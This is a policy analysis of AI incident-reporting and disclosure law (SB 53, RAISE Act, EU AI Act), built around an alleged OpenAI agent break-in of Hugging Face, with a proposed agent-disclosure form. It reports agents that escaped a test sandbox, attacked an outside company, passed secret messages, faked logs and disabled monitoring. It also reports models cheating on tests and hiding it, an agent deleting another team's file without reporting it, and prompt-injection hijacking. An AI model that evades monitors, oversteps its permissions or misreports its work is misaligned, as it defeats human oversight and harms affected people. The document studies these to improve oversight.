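California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a report covering the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of the risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

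Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments followed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The New York act exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

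The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Developers of general-purpose models have the most duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 73 covers incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The EU has delayed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

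| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Mostly December 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, with a link to New York | Developers of models with systemic risk | Companies that supply the systems |
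| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summary of training data; under the code, some safety summaries | Entry in an EU database |
| Reportable incidents | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or weight theft; dangerous deception of the developer | Similar to California's | Death, serious harm, major disruption or rights violations; the code adds serious cyber breaches | Death, serious harm, major disruption or rights violations |
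| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determination; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
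| What stays confidential | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Summaries of catastrophic risk | Trade secrets and other sensitive information | Trade secrets and other sensitive information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats by one account | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set nationally, generally up to the same amounts |

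If a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue fails to report an incident, California could fine it at most $1 million under SB 53, while the EU could fine it up to $1.2 billion. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but it provides penalties only for large ones. Accounts of New York's maximum fine differ. Morrison Foerster gives $1 million per violation, while Governor Hochul's office announced up to $3 million for repeat violations.

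New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could expire later than California's 15-day deadline because the two periods start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes terms under which New York's starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer discovered an incident on March 1 and took 20 days to decide that it qualified, the report would be due on March 16 in California and on March 24 in New York. A developer in California could still argue that it had not "discovered" a critical incident until it knew the incident was critical. Item 1.05's deadline also depends on when the company makes its decision, but the rule at least requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay".

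The public will learn little from the California reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information, but there are so few frontier developers that this report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

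### Agents, autonomy and permissions

SB 53 does not mention AI agents. A developer must publish a model's intended uses, but it could write "office tasks" and not disclose whether an agent running on the model can send money without approval. The act comes closest to addressing autonomy by requiring the safety framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer decides how much detail to give.

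Because a large developer must follow its own framework, how that framework defines autonomy can have legal consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without the required safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI maintained that its framework required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. Whether OpenAI had kept a binding promise therefore depended partly on how autonomous the model was, and SB 53 leaves the company to define and measure autonomy itself.

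The EU rules cover autonomy and permissions more directly, but most of the disclosure is not public. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The code also lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk that developers should examine. Developers send this analysis to the Commission's AI Office, and the code calls for a public summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

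A company that supplies a high-risk system must also tell its business customers how people can oversee it. This requirement would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that pays household bills.

Many companies build agents on models that someone else trained. Suppose a start-up builds an accounting agent this way. It chooses which bank accounts the agent can reach and which payments need approval, so it knows the most about the agent's permissions. But SB 53 covers only companies that train frontier models, and its computing threshold counts what "the person has used", so fine-tuning that uses little computing would not bring the start-up under the law. New York's act also leaves out companies that only build applications on others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

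In the EU, the start-up would normally take over the model developer's duties only if it modified the model using more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. It would have to report serious incidents under Article 73 if its agent counted as high-risk, but an agent that did ordinary bookkeeping would not.

The developer of the underlying model might never hear about an accounting agent's mistakes. In New York, if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to a governor's memo quoted in the same firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The company that modified the model has no matching duty to supply the missing facts.

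### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Tampering with or theft of a model's weights** (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury. The agents stole Hugging Face's data, not a frontier model's weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt.
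- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits, because the definition includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again without any known injury.
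- **Deception of the developer.** A model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

A loss far below a billion dollars probably doesn't satisfy the catastrophic-risk clause, because that figure is part of the definition of the risk. Someone could still argue that any harm is enough, since the clause itself sets no minimum. The act also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

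The deception clause is much harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the developer used those logs for monitoring, faking them is a clear example of deception. METR published this on August 26, so Snow testified before the public evidence was complete. His office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

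The act excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only if they are designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this exclusion too broadly when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It could reply that hiding from monitors is part of hacking, but its agents were supposed to attack targets inside the test, not OpenAI's own monitoring.

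Disclosure rules can also cover internal testing. California's SB 53 covers the risks of developing and using a model as well as those of selling it, and an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. New York will ask for the same information, according to IRMI.

The least clear phrase is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not set a baseline or a method for measuring the increase. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company, which seems like good evidence of increased risk. A developer could reply that it already knew its models could do this, so the attack revealed the risk without increasing it. I expect a court would find either reading reasonable.

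A discovery OpenAI reported in early October may fit the deception clause better. Agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show that catastrophic risk increased.

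If the July break-in qualified as a critical incident and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, its report was due by August 4. If OpenAI should have recognized a critical incident on June 27, when its monitoring tool raised an alert, the report was due by July 12, the second day of the attack. Even then, the report would have gone confidentially to the state, and Hugging Face would have learned of it only if officials had passed on a warning.

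New York's act was not yet in force, but its deception clause is nearly identical, so the same doubts would arise. A developer that concluded the clause did not apply would never start counting the 72 hours it has to report an incident.

It is also uncertain whether the intrusion met the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". No one is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and it stopped the intrusion itself, so any disruption was probably not the "serious and irreversible" kind the Act requires. The theft of personal data could breach EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but OpenAI described the stolen material as code, credentials and limited internal data. It is unclear whether stolen code and the cost of repairing servers amount to "serious harm to property".

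The code of practice is clearer because it expressly includes cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report to the AI Office. It made a public announcement on July 21, but a blog post does not replace a report. The code is voluntary, though, and cannot widen the act's definition of a serious incident.

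OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act did not apply, because the act excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market. KQED reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. The exclusion fits the pre-release model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had removed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards for the test. Article 73 would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, since a hacking test is not one of the act's high-risk uses.

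### What authorities did

California, through its Attorney General's Office, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. In a claim that resembles a securities case over a half-truth, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

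Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from allegedly risky practices, Boone reported. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that was not in its July announcement. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, which might include both a harmless detour and an attack on a hospital. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had publicly described only a small share of the incidents.

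Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages but withheld details of "the full universe of incidents", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

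Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged agent incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the allegations are accurate, most of these incidents would also fall below SB 53's harm thresholds.

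California has no routine way to check whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

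Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models. A formal investigation could settle whether the research exclusion covers tests in which agents attack outside systems. The answer would matter more for future incidents than any fine, because the worst known cases happened during testing.

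Reports to regulators can also expose a company to lawsuits from investors. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and left out that it had dragged her about 20 feet. In March 2025 a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with what it had to tell regulators and let investors' key claims go ahead. A developer that reports an agent incident confidentially would likewise have to be careful about what it tells the public.

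### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing, Fortune reported. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Developers could not release one without taking part and supplying the information the department requested, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The government would get much more information than it does under SB 53, but it would get it before a model's release, when some of the model's later failures are still unknown.

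In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates criticized the bill as too weak. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

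The wording matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal law removed the state's incident reporting requirement without adding a similar one, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. SB 53 also offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports, since California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

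### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, under a standard from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large social networks to report how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

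Courts have applied the same limit to securities disclosure. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make companies trace certain minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not force companies to say their products were not "conflict free". The judges thought the label implied that the companies were morally responsible for the war. Companies still had to file reports about their supply chains.

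Elon Musk's xAI is testing how these limits apply to AI. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government reported. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI appealed the decision.

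These cases suggest that a duty to publish facts about agents would be easier to defend than a duty to discuss their dangers. The facts could include how many times an agent entered a system without permission and which actions need a person's approval. A required discussion of whether an agent might escape human control would involve more opinion. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers write their frameworks in their own words, but this also makes the frameworks harder to compare.

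## What should developers disclose about autonomy and permissions?

Outsiders who want to know how autonomously an agent acts, or what permissions it has, depend mostly on what its developer volunteers. Companies describe their agents' features in detail but are much less consistent in describing their limits. Research on securities disclosure supports using a short form with specific, comparable entries rather than a general discussion of risk. Developers could fill in much of the form from existing documentation, but entries about what agents and their users actually do would be harder to complete.

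### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, such as the tools an agent can use and which actions need a user's approval. The agents were 12 chat assistants with tools, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for office work. The researchers relied on public information as of the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

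They graded autonomy on a five-level scale that Feng and two co-authors published in 2025. The level depends on the role left to the user. The last column applies the scale to an agent that pays household bills.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user asks what a bill says, then pays it |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent fills in the payment and the user checks and sends it |
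| L3 | Consultant | The agent handles the month's bills and asks for the user's preferences along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent pays the bills and turns to the user only when something blocks it |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays everything and the user can only watch |

Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3, and browser agents between L4 and L5. Agents on the business platforms often reached L3 to L5 once they were running. Most agents cover a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs from L1 to L4 because a user can keep it in a planning mode that resembles a chatbot or let it take many steps without approval. A buyer can't tell from "L1–L4" how the agent will behave in their office, and would learn more from a list of the steps that need approval and the settings that remove that requirement.

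In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that the researchers had found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields (15%). A revised version of the paper gives 227 (17%). Both figures make the companies look more open about safety than they are, because the fields include easy ones such as the developer's name and the product's website. In the revised paper, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) are empty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests.

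Only four agents had their own "system card", a formal document about safety and testing: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these were also the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Even four may be too high, because the entry for Claude Code refers to a section on misuse in the card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, and elsewhere the paper counts only two agents with a dedicated card. The distinction between an agent's card and its model's card matters because one model can power both an agent that only reads and an agent that spends money.

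Staufer and colleagues also distinguished "none found", where they could find no information about a feature, from "none", where they had confirmed that it did not exist. Four of the agents had no documented way for the user to stop them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the control is missing or just undocumented. A mandatory form should settle such questions by accepting "none" but not "none found".

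### Agent documentation in 2026

Some developers have since published more about permissions. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. Each dot has its own computer, and users define what it can do independently, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since December 2, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

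Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's pages on the agent's permissions. The user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. A dot can ask before it opens each new site, or the user can choose "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. Users must change passwords and transfer money themselves. OpenAI also warns that its defenses reduce but do not eliminate the risk that hidden instructions on a web page will hijack the agent.

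Most of this information could go straight into a disclosure form, but for now a reader has to assemble it. Xcelcor, a security site, used five OpenAI pages but could not find a list of the websites that dots can sign in to, or instructions for removing a login from ChatGPT's own password manager. Dots were available to subscribers "in supported regions" according to one page and "worldwide" according to another.

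System cards contain more measurements, but they can leave out how an agent got its results. Kouremetis (2026) writes in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported, without an audit for cheating, that the model passed nearly every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up a published solution. A reader who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the models' skill and not know that they had cheated.

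### What to ask about autonomy

Developers should define *task length* as the time an agent works between human inputs. An agent that works for three hours but checks with someone every ten minutes is more closely supervised than one that works alone for an hour. Developers should report the median and the longest 1%, because an average wouldn't show the few long runs in which most of the unsupervised work may happen. They should also count actions as well as minutes, since a faster model does more in each minute.

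In the list of *steps that need approval*, developers should state whether one approval covers one action or many. "A dot needs your approval to sign in" is accurate, but a user could take it to mean that the dot will ask at every visit.

*Human intervention* is the share of requests that people refuse or change, and the share of tasks that they stop. If users refuse only 1% of requests, the agent may be making good requests or the users may have stopped reading them. The time people take to decide helps distinguish these cases, since someone who approves a 14-item order in two seconds has not checked it.

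Developers should also state on the form whether an agent can start work on its own, what triggers it to start, how many other agents it can start or contact, and whether those agents get the same permissions. Before the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about what their agents could reach, so each entry about a limit should include the date someone last tested it.

### What to ask about permissions

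Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of which permissions cause trouble. The project collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from software developers' forums, and sorted them with a language model. It classed 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorized access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. Nobody verified the complaints, and without a count of all the tasks agents performed, they don't show how often these problems occur. They still suggest that a disclosure form should ask what an agent can delete as carefully as it asks which passwords the agent can use.

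For *accounts and credentials*, the developer should state which kinds the agent can use, whether the model receives the password, and how long a login lasts. For *network access*, it should state which sites and systems the agent can read and which it can change. *Spending limits* should be given per purchase and per day, because a $500 limit per purchase does little if the agent can make a hundred purchases. The *irreversible actions* to disclose include payments, permanent deletions, published posts and sent messages.

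Default settings probably deserve more attention than the most permissive ones, since many people never change them. Developers should disclose the default, the most permissive setting they allow, and the share of customers who have changed the default.

*Revocation* often has several parts. A user can pause a dot in its profile, but signing it out of a website means clearing the site's cookies in another menu. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the dot but doesn't delete what the dot already has. A form should give the steps, how quickly they take effect, and what the agent keeps afterwards.

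### Measuring what agents do

Settings show what an agent may do, and tests give some evidence of whether it stays within them. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

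A model's conduct on such small tasks may also predict its conduct on important ones, according to an argument quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). But small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan runs each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs. In a test of exactly 125 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single run, so the results do not show that it is more honest than GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%. Chance cannot explain the gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

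Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* produced rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. On cybersecurity exercises, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, while two earlier audits he cites found it in 3.4% of successful attempts and 0.3% of all logs. Some of that difference comes from the different denominators. Developers who could choose their own test could easily pick one that makes their agents look good, so a rule should specify the test and require developers to report the number of runs, the version and the settings.

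Because tests cannot replace counts from real use, developers should check a random sample of their agents' actions in real use and report how many went beyond what the user had authorized. They should count from logs instead of asking the agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

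Finally, developers should disclose the *share of activity they monitor*, because they will find few problems in the rest. This share varies by customer. For example, OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers who do not want it to retain their data. Software would check their requests, and OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chose to share more. Developers should therefore report separately the activity that software checks and the activity that their own staff can investigate.

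### A filled-in form

Suppose a company sells Stockhand, an invented agent that buys supplies for small businesses. It could describe the agent like this:

> Stockhand makes purchasing easier while keeping you in control. We built in robust safeguards, including human oversight where appropriate, and we continue to monitor performance. Like all AI systems, Stockhand may make mistakes or take actions you did not intend.

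Or it could fill in a form for July to September 2026, when Stockhand placed 200,000 orders. In the last column, "Index" marks a question Staufer and colleagues already ask, "extended" marks one that goes further than theirs, and "new" marks one inferred from the securities research and the agent incidents of 2026. No law requires this form, and no study has tested it.

| Field | Stockhand's entry | Origin |
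|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | Median 4 minutes; over 3 hours in the longest 1% of runs | New |
| Steps that need approval | Every order above $500; the first order from any supplier | Index |
| Human intervention | 30,000 requests; customers refused or changed 4%; median decision time 6 seconds | New |
| Starting work | Orders when stock runs low; can start five copies of itself to compare prices, but the copies cannot pay | New |
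| Accounts and credentials | Customer's supplier accounts; model does not see passwords; logins last 30 days | New |
| Network access | Reads any website; orders only from suppliers on the customer's list; last tested September 15 | Extended |
| Spending without approval | $500 an order, $2,000 a day; last tested September 15 | New |
| Irreversible actions | Pays; accepts suppliers' terms of sale | Extended |
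| Defaults | Spending limits above are defaults; customers can raise them tenfold, and 12% have raised them | Extended |
| Revocation | Stop button blocks new orders within a minute; supplier logins stay open until they expire or the customer signs out | Extended |
| Unauthorized actions | 10 in a random sample of 20,000 monitored orders | New |
| Cheating test | 3% of 500 runs in the required outside test, at default settings | Extended |
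| Monitoring | Software checks 92% of orders, and staff can investigate them; the other 8% come from customers who keep their records private | Extended |

The paragraph would still be true if the agent had no spending limit and the company read its logs only once a year. A shop owner can work out from the form that, at the default settings, a hijacked Stockhand could spend up to $6,000 over a three-day weekend without anyone's approval. The money could go only to suppliers the owner had already listed, which makes theft harder. An owner who wants to stop using Stockhand also learns that the stop button does not close the supplier accounts.

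An insurer could also estimate the total number of unauthorized actions. The sample had ten in 20,000 orders, a rate of 0.05%, which implies about 92 among the 184,000 monitored orders. With so few cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 45 to 170. The rate for the 16,000 unmonitored orders is unknown. An engineer at a rival company might look first at the six-second median and wonder whether the approval step works at all.

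The form does not show how serious the ten unauthorized actions were, such as whether they were orders for extra boxes of paper or for a year's supply of the wrong chemical. And a customer who raised the spending limits tenfold would have to calculate for themselves that they could lose $60,000 over the same weekend.

### Which changes should trigger an update?

OpenAI launched its dots agents on September 29, 2026, gave them a way to pay on November 13 and let them use saved passwords on December 2. An annual disclosure form filed in September would have missed both additions. More changes are likely. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase, but Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the goal is for agents to have more control eventually. Removing that check would greatly increase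 an agent's autonomy with only a small change to the software.

A sensible rule would have developers update the form no later than the day on which they:

- remove an approval step, or let one approval cover more actions;
- add a kind of account, credential or tool, or widen network access;
- let the agent start tasks or other agents;
- raise a default or maximum spending limit by more than 25% since the last published form;
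- replace the underlying model.

These triggers are proposals, and the 25% figure is a guess at a workable number. Changes are measured against the last published form, so a developer can't avoid an update by raising a $500 limit $100 at a time. The deadline depends on when the developer switches a feature on, so nobody has to decide whether the change is material. Under Item 1.05, that decision can leave considerable room for delay.

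A developer that finds an entry was wrong should correct it within a few days. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic would have had to correct an entry stating that its test agents had no internet access. Developers can leave measured rates and changes that only tighten permissions for a quarterly update, but they should repeat the cheating test for a new model within perhaps 30 days. Every update should mark what changed.

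### When developer and deployer differ

Staufer and colleagues describe a typical case. HubSpot, a maker of business software, lets customers build agents from templates and automatically chooses among OpenAI's models to run them. Each customer decides which actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but an agent triggered by an event, such as a change in a database, can run in the background without it. Customers make these decisions without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the agents.

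The simplest division is for each company to report the facts it controls.

| Company | In the example | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | OpenAI | Test results for the model; changes to the model; what it monitors |
| Developer of the agent | HubSpot | Tools, defaults and loosest settings; test results for the whole agent; totals across customers |
| Deployer | HubSpot's customer | Settings it chose; who approves actions; unauthorized actions that affected outsiders |

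Most deployers should not have to publish anything. A florist that uses an agent to answer email could keep its settings on file and report unauthorized actions to the agent's developer. The developer would then include them in its totals. A bank whose agent deals with a million customers should publish its own form, because its choices affect more people than most developers' choices do.

The companies also need to share information with each other. If OpenAI replaces a model, HubSpot needs notice so that it can retest its agents. If HubSpot's customers report the same strange behavior, HubSpot needs to tell OpenAI, because other companies build on the same model. A disclosure rule could require both companies to share this information.

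A company that runs its own agents internally is both developer and deployer. The Index excludes these agents because it covers only public products. The 2026 break-ins happened in internal tests, so a disclosure rule limited to public products would miss the agents that have done some of the most serious known damage.

### Objections to publishing the details

**Details help attackers.** If criminals know that Stockhand needs approval only above $500, they can send invoices for $499. Staufer and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that the Index reports only public information and reveals no new weaknesses. That answer doesn't apply to a rule that would make companies publish new facts. Such a rule should cover only facts that an attacker could learn by opening an account. Anyone who signs up for Stockhand will see the $500 default, so hiding it from the public protects nobody.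 The rules that trigger an alert should stay private, because customers never see them and criminals would use them to avoid detection. A customer's own limits should also stay private, because an attacker couldn't learn them by opening an account.

The most serious objection is that metrics encourage gaming. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws that let agents score well on tests without doing the tasks, and built a tool that looks for such flaws automatically. A regulator could run a similar check before adopting a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items are fair.

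Developers could also change the agent for the test. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A developer could add such instructions for a test and then leave them out of the product. The tester should therefore use the same version and settings that customers get. If the instructions stay in the product, the lower rate is accurate and the rule has helped reduce cheating.

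Figures from real use need a different safeguard, which is to report most rates with the counts behind them. For example, Stockhand's developer could reduce the number of orders that customers refuse by asking for approval less often. A reader would notice only if the form also gave the number of approval requests.

Disclosure costs take a larger share of revenue from small developers. Suppose the measured entries cost $50,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a start-up with $1 million in sales and 0.005% for a company with $1 billion. Exempting every small company would still be a mistake, since a start-up's agent can have access to thousands of email accounts. Every developer could complete the entries about settings, which cost little because the people who built the agent already know the answers. The measured entries could become mandatory once an agent can move money, delete data or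 act in other people's accounts for more than, say, 10,000 users. Below that level, a start-up could refer to the model developer's test results and state that nobody has tested the complete agent.

Cost does not explain most of the current gaps. The Index selected prominent agents, many from very large companies, and had already filled in the entries, but few companies sent substantive comments.

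Settings differ by customer, so a single number for "the agent" could mislead almost everyone. Stockhand's entry lists the default, the maximum and the share of customers who changed the setting. Rates of unauthorized actions may also need to be broken down. If the 12% of customers with higher limits account for most of these actions, an average across all customers will understate the risk to that 12%. A developer should report the two groups separately whenever their rates differ a lot.

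### Public and confidential fields

Some entries need a different audience from others. The division below, also a proposal, depends on whether an attacker could learn the fact from an ordinary account, with exceptions for facts that only a customer or a regulator can use.

| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Approval steps; default and maximum limits; types of credentials; irreversible actions; how to revoke access; rates with their counts; share of activity monitored |
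| Customers | Log of their own agent's actions; their own settings; notice before the model changes |
| Regulator and outside evaluators | Rules that trigger alerts; known gaps in monitoring; unrepaired weaknesses; records behind the published rates; full permissions of internal agents |

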